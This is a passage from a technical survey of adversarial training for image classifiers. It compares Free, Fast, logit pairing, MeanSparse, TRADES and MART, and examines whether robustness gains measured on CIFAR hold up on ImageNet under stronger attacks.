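On both CIFAR datasets, Free training with $m = 8$ beats seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, even $m = 4$ beats two-step PGD by 3.7 points, but on ImageNet the same setting loses to two-step PGD by 4.5 points. Both $m = 4$ comparisons come from one team, which kept the other ImageNet settings identical.

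The two-step attack may have been weaker on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, though. On ImageNet, each step could change a colour value by 2, so two steps covered the full radius of 4. The CIFAR-100 runs used code from Mądry and colleagues, whose attack takes steps of 2 at a radius of 8. If the runs kept that step size, two steps could cover only half the radius, and two-step PGD would look worse on CIFAR-100 than it should.

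The best value of $m$ also differed between the two datasets. Going from four repeats to eight raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points but lowered it on ImageNet by 3.4 points, from 43.4% to 40.0% at a radius of 2/255. Using the best CIFAR setting on ImageNet would therefore have understated the method's robust accuracy there.

Two-step PGD took 3.5 times as long as Free training on ImageNet, so the two methods were compared at different amounts of compute. Free training of the deeper ResNet-152 reached 36.0%, nearly matching two-step PGD on ResNet-50. It took about 2.4 times as long as Free training of ResNet-50, which was still less time than two-step PGD took.

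### A random start and a larger step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that Free training worked mainly because each attack starts from a perturbation left over from the previous batch, and not from the clean image. They therefore went back to FGSM and added a random starting point $\eta$, drawn uniformly from the allowed range:

$$\delta = \Pi_S\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

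Suppose a colour value is 100, the radius is 8 and the random start is 103. With a step of $\alpha = 10$ and a positive gradient, the value goes to 113 and the projection reduces it to 108. If the gradient is negative, the value goes to 93, and the projection leaves it unchanged because the lower limit is 92.

Results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on these details. Wong and his co-authors trained a small ResNet at 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times:

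| Start | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.0% |

They recommended a step of 1.25 times the radius, or 10/255 here. They also used a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic, both borrowed from a competition for fast ordinary training. For ImageNet, they began with small images and enlarged them in two stages. The next table compares their method, usually called Fast training, with two others under the same PGD test.

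| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Time, 1 GPU | ImageNet, 4/255 | Time, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 46.1% | 12 minutes | 30.2% | 12 hours |
| Free | 46.2% | 21 minutes | 31.1% | 52 hours |
| Seven-step PGD | 50.7% | 69 minutes | – | – |

Twelve hours on four GPUs is about 49 GPU hours, whereas early PGD training on ImageNet needed thousands. Fast training nearly matches Free training in robust accuracy on both datasets, although its clean accuracy on ImageNet is lower (55.5% against 60.4%).

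The single-step attack accounts for only part of the saving. All the CIFAR-10 runs in the table use the faster learning-rate schedule and lower precision, but Free training on ImageNet uses neither of these, and it doesn't use the smaller images. When Wong and colleagues gave Free training these improvements and the same compute as Fast training, its robust accuracy on ImageNet fell to 27.8%, whereas the speed-ups had barely changed it on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues warned that they had not tuned Free training for the ImageNet schedule, so the drop may come from the settings rather than the method.

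### What the extra steps buy

Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't support their claim that Fast training was as effective as PGD training. With the same network and the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD was 4.6 points better. Fast training does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found a similar gap, with averages over five runs of 45.6% for Fast training and 50.5% for ten-step PGD.

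On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared Fast training only with Free training, which had already performed worse than two-step PGD training there. Their claim that Fast training matches PGD training in robustness was therefore untested on ImageNet.

The cleanest evidence is the ImageNet comparison by Singh and colleagues, in which a second attack step raised robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5% but required about 50% more compute. The network was ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, meaning that its first layers process the image in several small convolutions. Each setting was run only once, so the 1.1-point gain could be partly chance.

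If we add the 0.7 points from a third step in their longer run, the gain from one step to three may be around two points. This is smaller than the gap of nearly five points on CIFAR-10, but that comparison involves seven or ten steps and a larger radius. The radius probably explains much of the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step and multi-step training also performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 6/255.

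Free training's 4.5-point deficit on ImageNet is harder to reconcile with these small gains. But besides changing the number of attack steps, Free training repeats batches and carries perturbations over between unrelated images. The comparison by Singh and colleagues is therefore the better estimate of what a second step adds to a modern training recipe.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the step-size table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term that Wong and colleagues introduced. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one case while training with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored training only with FGSM would have thought the network had become much more robust.

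To see what had changed, they measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

This gradient alignment is 1 when the loss is linear within the radius and about 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The same thing happened in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

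A random start helps FGSM training, but the more varied perturbations it produces aren't essential. Wong and colleagues thought this variety explained the benefit, since plain FGSM always moves a value by the full radius. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD's perturbations to the full radius as well, training still worked, with 50.6% robust accuracy compared with 50.5% for normal PGD.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For an image with $d$ colour values, the average squared length is

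$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, this gives a typical length of $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, the same as if every value had moved by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. They then trained with plain FGSM, without a random start, using a step of 7/255. This reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Plain FGSM with a step of 8/255 reached only 36.4%, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse.

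This also explains why the radius matters so much. Combining their results with Wong and colleagues' ImageNet run at 4/255 gives the following picture:

| Radius | CIFAR-10, plain FGSM | CIFAR-10, random start | ImageNet, plain FGSM | ImageNet, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | works | works | works | works |
| 6/255 | works | works | works | collapses |
| 8/255 | collapses | works | – | – |
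| 10/255 | collapses | collapses | – | – |

At ImageNet's usual radius of 4/255, neither plain FGSM nor the random-start version collapsed. This matches CIFAR-10 results at the same radius, but not those at CIFAR's usual 8/255. At 6/255 on ImageNet, the random-start version lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, which is the opposite of a random start's effect on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat the ImageNet runs because of the compute needed, so this reversal could be due to chance in a single run.

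However, the length of the perturbation doesn't predict collapse across datasets. A full-radius perturbation at 4/255 on ImageNet is about 3.5 times as long as one at 8/255 on CIFAR, yet plain FGSM training collapsed only on CIFAR. Collapse also seems possible on ImageNet at larger radii. Kurakin and colleagues trained at up to 16/255, and their network had the same symptoms: high accuracy against single-step attacks, almost none against some multi-step attacks, and gradients that were a poor guide to the worst perturbation.

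### Remedies and the radius problem

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Wong and colleagues attacked one training batch with five-step PGD after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy on that batch suddenly fell. This raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 38.9%, still well below the 46.1% of Fast training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. At 16/255, Fast training with early stopping reached only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD, and GradAlign narrowed such gaps. But the penalty depends on a gradient, and differentiating through that gradient makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training. By a rough count of gradient computations, five-step PGD would take about as long.

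"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" tested GradAlign on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255. It concluded that GradAlign was unnecessary at the two smaller radii because plain FGSM training didn't collapse. At 6/255, training was stable both with and without GradAlign. GradAlign can therefore run at ImageNet scale, but the collapse it prevents on CIFAR-10 did not occur in these experiments.

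Later remedies aim to prevent collapse with less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign by comparing the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time. They then dropped the comparison and kept only the noise added to the image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, a few attacked training images have a lower loss than the clean originals, although the attack is supposed to raise it. Penalizing these cases prevents the collapse with little extra computation. *SORA* (2026) describes further methods that adapt the step size during training or for each image. Because there are now so many variants, *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common framework for comparing them fairly.

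For all of these remedies, a large gain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or above may come mostly from avoiding a collapse. Such a gain would shrink to almost nothing on ImageNet at 4/255, where there is no collapse to prevent, even if the remedy worked perfectly. A useful ImageNet test would compare the remedy with plain FGSM at 4/255, to see whether it still adds any robustness, and again at 6/255 or 8/255 with several runs of each.

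## Gains that depended on the attack: logit pairing and MeanSparse

If the attack used to measure robustness is too weak, a method can appear to help on both CIFAR and ImageNet without making networks more robust on either. Adversarial logit pairing (2018) and MeanSparse (2024) had published gains on both ImageNet and smaller datasets. Most of these gains shrank or disappeared when other researchers attacked the networks more thoroughly.

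### Adversarial logit pairing

A network's logits are the scores it gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Adversarial training teaches the network to give an attacked image the correct label, but doesn't tell it which clean image the attacked one came from. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow supplied this information through an extra loss term:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

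$J$ is the usual classification loss on a batch of $m$ clean images $x_i$ and their attacked versions $\tilde{x}_i$. The function $f$ gives the logits, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. Suppose a clean picture of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", while the attacked version scores 5 and 4. The network classifies both correctly, but the new term still penalizes it because the scores changed by 4 and 2.

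The paper reports no CIFAR results for this method. Its small datasets were MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The baseline in each row is PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images.

| Dataset | Radius | Attack steps | Baseline | With logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 40 | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | up to 10 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

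The gain on ImageNet was 24 points, about ten times the gain on SVHN, but the ImageNet test was easier to pass in two ways.

First, all the ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to push each image towards one particular wrong class. Kannan and her co-authors followed earlier advice in choosing targeted attacks, because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and confusing two of them is hardly a meaningful failure. However, when robust accuracy is measured, any wrong answer normally counts as a success for the attacker.

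Second, the attack was short. It took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so it could move a colour value by at most 20/255. The allowed range was 32/255 wide, from 16/255 below the original value to 16/255 above it, so a value that started near one end could never reach the other.

### The first re-evaluation

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and her co-authors had released. They first used the released evaluation code and found that accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, with the radius still at 16/255.

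Under targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also scored about 0% at this radius, so the defence added almost no robustness.

The difference between 0.6% and 0.1% is small because both attacks nearly always succeeded, but the choice of attack matters more for a partly robust network. Engstrom et al. point out that this choice also affects training. Adversarial training is meant to use the perturbation that raises the loss most, whereas a targeted attack searches for the one that maximizes the probability of a chosen wrong class. Logit pairing on ImageNet used targeted attacks in both training and testing.

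Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why the original attack had failed. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image, so PGD needed more steps to find the adversarial examples that were still there.

This result doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure. Kannan and her co-authors privately told Engstrom and colleagues that the figure came from other networks, which they had not released. The released network was also trained to classify only clean images, with attacked images used in the pairing term, whereas the paper mainly recommended training on both clean and attacked images.

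The unreleased network did better than the baseline under attacks transferred from other networks, with 46.7% accuracy compared with 36.5%. Such attacks don't use the defended network's gradients, so bumps in its loss can't interfere with them. But ensemble adversarial training scored 47.1% on the same test and only 1.3% against an attacker who knew the weights. The transfer result is therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

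### What remained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) filled part of this gap in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* by training networks with and without logit pairing on several datasets. They also tested logit squeezing, a method from the paper that introduced logit pairing. It penalizes large logits and takes less computation because it needs no adversarial examples during training.

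They used two versions of PGD at a radius of 16/255. The weak one took ten steps of 2/255 from one random start. The strong one took 400 steps of 4/255 from each of 100 random starts, and an image counted as robust only if every attempt failed. "Half adversarial" in the table means half the training images were attacked, as Kannan and her co-authors had recommended.

| Training | CIFAR-10, weak | CIFAR-10, strong | Tiny ImageNet, weak | Tiny ImageNet, strong |
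|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary + logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial + logit pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Fully adversarial + logit pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

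Logit squeezing ranked first on CIFAR-10 under the weak attack, ahead of every form of adversarial training, but scored only 1.7% under the strong attack. On MNIST, its score similarly fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. A researcher who used only the default attack would have seen logit squeezing beat ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and could reasonably have expected it to help on ImageNet too.

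Adversarial logit pairing did better, adding 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet under the strong attack when combined with half-adversarial training. But on Tiny ImageNet, training only on attacked images raised the score by 6.9 points without any pairing. Adding logit pairing to that gained only 0.2 points more, or two of the 1,000 images Mosbach and colleagues tested.

Pairing without adversarial classification, the version in the released ImageNet network, reached 10.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The gain seems to have held up under a strong attack on CIFAR-10 but not to have carried over to Tiny ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differed and the Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted, in both training and testing. Mosbach and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the remaining CIFAR-10 gain came from a distorted loss rather than real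 robustness.

They also tested a released Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and her co-authors had first trained on all of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the weak attack to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

SPSA, an attack that estimates its direction from the network's outputs without computing gradients, did not expose the problem either. Logit squeezing kept 13.6% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10, eight times the upper limit that the strong PGD attack had established.

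### MeanSparse

MeanSparse modifies a network that has already been through adversarial training. It acts on activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. For each channel it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations over the training images, and replaces any activation $a$ close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$h(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

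The constant $\alpha$ sets how wide the flattened region is. If $\mu$ = 0.2, $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $\alpha$ = 0.2, every activation between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. If an attacker then raises an activation from 0.25 to 0.28, the input to the next layer doesn't change. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to correct classification but give an attacker something to exploit.

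The operator also makes the attacker's gradient zero through any activation inside the flattened region, because the output there is constant. If the attacker pushed the activation a little further, to 0.31, it would pass through unchanged and the output would jump from 0.2 to 0.31, but a gradient attack can't detect this jump from the zero gradient.

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in their work on obfuscated gradients. The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces $h$ with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient then points towards 0.31 as if the flat region weren't there, and the attacker still uses the forward pass to check whether the resulting image fools the real network.

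RobustBench lists two MeanSparse networks for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. For all three, the best-known score comes from AutoAttack's two APGD attacks combined with BPDA. The ImageNet scores in the last column of the table come from the model list by Croce and colleagues. Each base score is the published score of the unmodified network.

| Dataset and network | Base network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known |
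|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.64% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse gained 1.0 to 2.1 points on the CIFAR datasets. With BPDA, all three modified networks scored lower than the originals. The modification lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1 points or less on every dataset.

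On ImageNet, MeanSparse's first reported gain was 0.08 points (four images in a test of 5,000), which brought the score to 59.64%. Its score in the model list is 0.64 points below the base network's, and the second ImageNet network scores 0.26 points below its own base. Croce and colleagues don't name the attack behind these two scores. The scores probably come from a re-evaluation like the one for CIFAR-10, where the list gives the score under the adaptive attack, 73.10%. The listed network may also use a different threshold, which could explain part of the fall from 59.64%.

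The ImageNet differences are only 32 and 13 images, too few to show that MeanSparse does harm. Like the CIFAR results, they show no benefit.

### How one error appears on several datasets

Since an attack gives only an upper bound, measured robust accuracy is the true value $r$ plus an error $s$ that is zero or positive. If 0 stands for the base network and 1 for the modified one, the measured gain is

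$$(r_1 + s_1) - (r_0 + s_0) = (r_1 - r_0) + (s_1 - s_0).$$

A method that makes a network harder to attack without making it more robust raises $s_1$ and leaves $r_1$ unchanged. If the method disturbs gradients the same way on every dataset, and researchers use the same attack each time, the false gain will appear on every dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the true robustness of the larger modified network is at most 73.10%, 0.61 points below the base network's measured score. MeanSparse can therefore have raised true robustness only if AutoAttack overestimated the base network's robustness by more than 0.61 points.

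That seems unlikely. RobustBench lists eleven CIFAR-10 networks, most of them ordinary wide ResNets, whose developers ran both AutoAttack and another attack that targets many wrong classes. The additional attack lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, the newer attack MALT lowered the score of MeanSparse's base network by 0.01 points. AutoAttack measures robustness much more accurately for conventional adversarially trained networks than for networks that contain an unusual operation.

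If a method works on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its gain probably doesn't come from settings that happen to suit small images. But if the same attack produced both results, the gain could still come from a weakness in that attack. Testing a CIFAR network with one adaptive attack would be a better check for this than AutoAttack scores on three more datasets.

AutoAttack has a good record on methods that leave the network's operations unchanged, such as adding training images or training for longer. Methods that add thresholds, penalize logits or otherwise reshape the network's outputs and gradients need a test designed for them.

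Automatic warnings catch only some unreliable AutoAttack scores. RobustBench flags the score of one CIFAR-10 network as potentially unreliable. The network contains a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation, and its AutoAttack score of 71.28% is 7 points above its best-known score. None of the three MeanSparse entries for CIFAR has this warning, although their scores fell by 2.2 to 3.1 points.

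### Attacking ImageNet networks thoroughly

Testing an ImageNet network with an attack as strong as the one Mosbach and colleagues used could take about as much computation as training the network. Their attack needs 400 × 100 = 40,000 gradient computations for each image on which it fails to fool the network, so 5,000 images could require up to 200 million. Adversarial training with two attack steps needs about 192 million for 50 passes over the ImageNet training set. Mosbach and colleagues limited the computation in their own tests by using 1,000 images and, on CIFAR-10, a small 20-layer ResNet.

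Adaptive evaluations also take up researchers' scarce time. Croce and colleagues describe them as very time-consuming and inherently unstandardized. Someone has to study the defence, find which part blocks the attack, and write a replacement. It makes sense to start on CIFAR, where each attempt runs quickly, and many evaluations never continue to ImageNet.

But an evaluation can be stronger with fewer attacks. The one that overturned the MeanSparse results on CIFAR used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both versions of APGD, and replaced one operation in the gradient computation (BPDA). It found adversarial examples that the full ensemble had missed. Croce and colleagues also suggest the same two attacks, without BPDA, as a lighter version of AutoAttack for quick checks. In their test on 50 CIFAR-10 images, a simple PGD attack left 58% accuracy and the two APGD attacks left 52%, after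 17 seconds of computation.

If a method modifies an existing network, evaluators can run a check that takes even less compute. They attack the original network and feed the resulting images to the modified one. Once those images exist, the test takes a single forward pass per image and needs no gradients from the modified network. RobustBench's best known score for the neural ODE network, 64.20%, comes from adding such transferred attacks to AutoAttack. The original network scores 66.56%, so an apparent gain of almost 5 points became a loss of more than 2. The same check would take little compute on ImageNet, because measuring the base network's score usually produces the adversarial examples already.

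## Changes to the training loss

Like logit pairing, many later defences keep the architecture and change the loss or the weight update. New defences on CIFAR usually take this form, so loss changes are the most direct test of whether CIFAR rankings carry over to ImageNet. Two losses, TRADES and MART, and a modified weight update called adversarial weight perturbation have become standard baselines.

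On CIFAR, the ranking of these methods depends on the network and differs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. There is much less evidence from ImageNet. Three broad studies of adversarial training on ImageNet did not compare losses. A recent method tested on both CIFAR and ImageNet gained about one point on ImageNet over a baseline that its developers probably didn't train themselves.

### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES by splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right until a permitted perturbation changes its answer. PGD training mixes the two in a single loss on attacked images, while TRADES has a term for each:

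$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p$ gives the network's class probabilities, $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes an attack that takes a few PGD steps to increase this divergence, whereas the attack in ordinary PGD training increases the classification loss.

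Suppose a network gives a clean picture of a cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. PGD training would assign a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. In TRADES the clean image contributes −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.09.$$

With $\beta = 6$, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the total loss is about 0.77, and most of it comes from the change in the network's answer.

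A larger $\beta$ makes a model more resistant to perturbations but lowers its clean accuracy, and the two effects can cancel out. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared TRADES with PGD training for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. TRADES lowered boundary error from 34.1% to 32.4% but raised natural error from 16.0% to 17.7%. Robust accuracy was almost the same, at 49.91% with TRADES and 49.97% with PGD training.

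### MART and adversarial weight perturbation

In TRADES, the correct label appears only in the clean term. If the network takes a clean cat for a dog, the divergence term rewards it for sticking to "dog" under attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, designed MART to treat such images differently. With $x'$ for the attacked image, the loss is

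$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

The two logarithms raise the probability of the correct class on the attacked image and lower that of the most likely wrong class. The last term is the divergence used in TRADES, multiplied by 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image. A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.2, and a probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.9. MART therefore puts more weight on keeping predictions stable for images that are hard for the network to classify.

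Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, attacked the network's weights as well as its images:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta + v, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch, the trainer first attacks the images, then shifts the weights by a perturbation $v$ in the direction that raises the loss. The shift in each layer is limited to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. The trainer computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. The reasoning is that a network whose loss stays low when its weights shift slightly will do better on images it hasn't seen. The method works with any loss, and people often combine it with TRADES.

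### Early stopping and tuning as rival explanations

A new loss looks better than it is if the baseline is poorly trained. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that PGD training on CIFAR-10 reaches its best robust test accuracy soon after the learning rate first drops. After that, robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy keeps rising, which is known as robust overfitting. They concluded that stopping PGD training at that peak matched the gains of nearly all recent changes to the method, including TRADES.

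In a hypothetical example, PGD training peaks at 51% robust accuracy and ends at 46%, while a new loss peaks at 52% and ends at 50%. Comparing the final networks gives a gain of four points, but comparing the best ones gives a gain of one. The other three points are a real improvement if nobody stops training early, but early stopping can provide them without the new loss. Those three points would also shrink on ImageNet if training there overfits less.

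*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) made a similar case about ordinary settings. It found that papers on CIFAR-10 used inconsistent settings, and that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, enough to hide the effect of most new losses. The best settings may not carry over to ImageNet either. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) found that increasing weight decay reduced robustness in its ImageNet networks, and notes that this differs from Pang et al.'s finding.

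Published baselines still differ by more than the gains claimed for most losses. For PGD training of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues report 48.45% robust accuracy and *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 50.96%. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports only 46.11% for the slightly deeper WRN-32-10. A loss that added four points to the weakest baseline would still fall short of the strongest.

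### The order changes before ImageNet comes in

Peng and colleagues mainly study architecture, but they trained several networks with all three losses on both CIFAR datasets, so their results are a useful test of how the losses rank. The "modified" networks in the table are their redesigns, with about as many parameters as the originals. All figures are AutoAttack scores at 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
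|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 49.97% | 49.91% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Modified ResNet-50 | 50.94% | 51.23% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 48.45% | 51.79% | 50.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Modified WRN-28-10 | 51.96% | 52.10% | 50.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 23.78% | 25.05% | 25.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Modified ResNet-50 | 24.99% | 25.83% | 26.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 23.64% | 25.47% | 25.78% |
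| CIFAR-100 | Modified WRN-28-10 | 25.14% | 25.68% | 26.11% |

MART ranks last with three of the four networks on CIFAR-10 but first with all four on CIFAR-100. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the ranking of the losses on CIFAR-100 is the exact reverse of that on CIFAR-10, even though the two datasets differ only in their classes and the number of images per class.

TRADES has a more consistent record, but its largest gain may not be reliable. It beats PGD training by 3.34 points with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.14 points once Peng and colleagues modify the network. Their modification raised the score of PGD training by 3.51 points, TRADES by 0.31 and MART by 0.51. The original PGD run may have been a poor one, which could explain this, as its score is 2.5 points below the *Robust Alignment* figure for the same network.

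The ranking of the losses also depends on the attack used to test them. Under 20-step PGD, MART ranks first on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks, but under AutoAttack it ranks last on two of those three. With the modified ResNet-50, for instance, MART leads PGD training by 1.3 points under the PGD attack and trails it by 1.8 under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have led to the wrong choice of loss.

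Wang and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They trained two networks on both CIFAR datasets with PGD training and seven variants that aim for a better balance of clean and robust accuracy, among them TRADES with $\beta$ = 1. Ranking the eight methods by their ℓ∞ AutoAttack scores gives these correlations:

| What changes | What stays the same | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.24 |
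| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | WRN-32-10 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18 to WRN-32-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 to WRN-32-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.74 |

Changing the dataset altered the methods' ranking more than changing the network did. With WRN-32-10, TRADES scored 3.7 points above PGD training on CIFAR-10 but 4.0 points below it on CIFAR-100. None of the seven variants beat PGD training on CIFAR-100 with either network. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, and each ran from its own public code, so some of the change in ranking reflects how well each method's settings suited the task. But a researcher who moves a method from CIFAR to ImageNet also faces the problem of unsuitable settings, usually with less compute to tune them.

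### Few comparisons on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues used only PGD and Fast training on ImageNet. In *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust image classifiers, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) list 25 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, none of which used TRADES, MART or adversarial weight perturbation. They considered it impractical to retrain earlier methods whose weights were not public. Liu and colleagues changed the augmentation, regularization, weight averaging and pre-training of their ImageNet networks one at a time, but kept the same adversarial training objective. We therefore cannot tell from any of the three studies how these losses rank on ImageNet.

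Compute may be part of the reason. The extra computation that TRADES needs for the clean image adds little to an update with a ten-step attack, but a lot to one with the short attacks common on ImageNet. An update with $K$ attack steps takes as much compute as $2K + 3$ forward passes with PGD training and $2K + 7$ with TRADES. TRADES therefore takes 17% more compute at ten steps (27 passes against 23) and 57% more at two (11 against 7). Two-step TRADES takes the same compute as four-step PGD training, so a fair ImageNet test would have to include that comparison.

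Scores collected from different papers can't replace a controlled test. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from different teams, using the same 1,000 images, and measured robust accuracies of 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9%. This six-point range is nearly twice the largest gain Peng and colleagues got from TRADES or MART on CIFAR.

### Generalist++ on both scales

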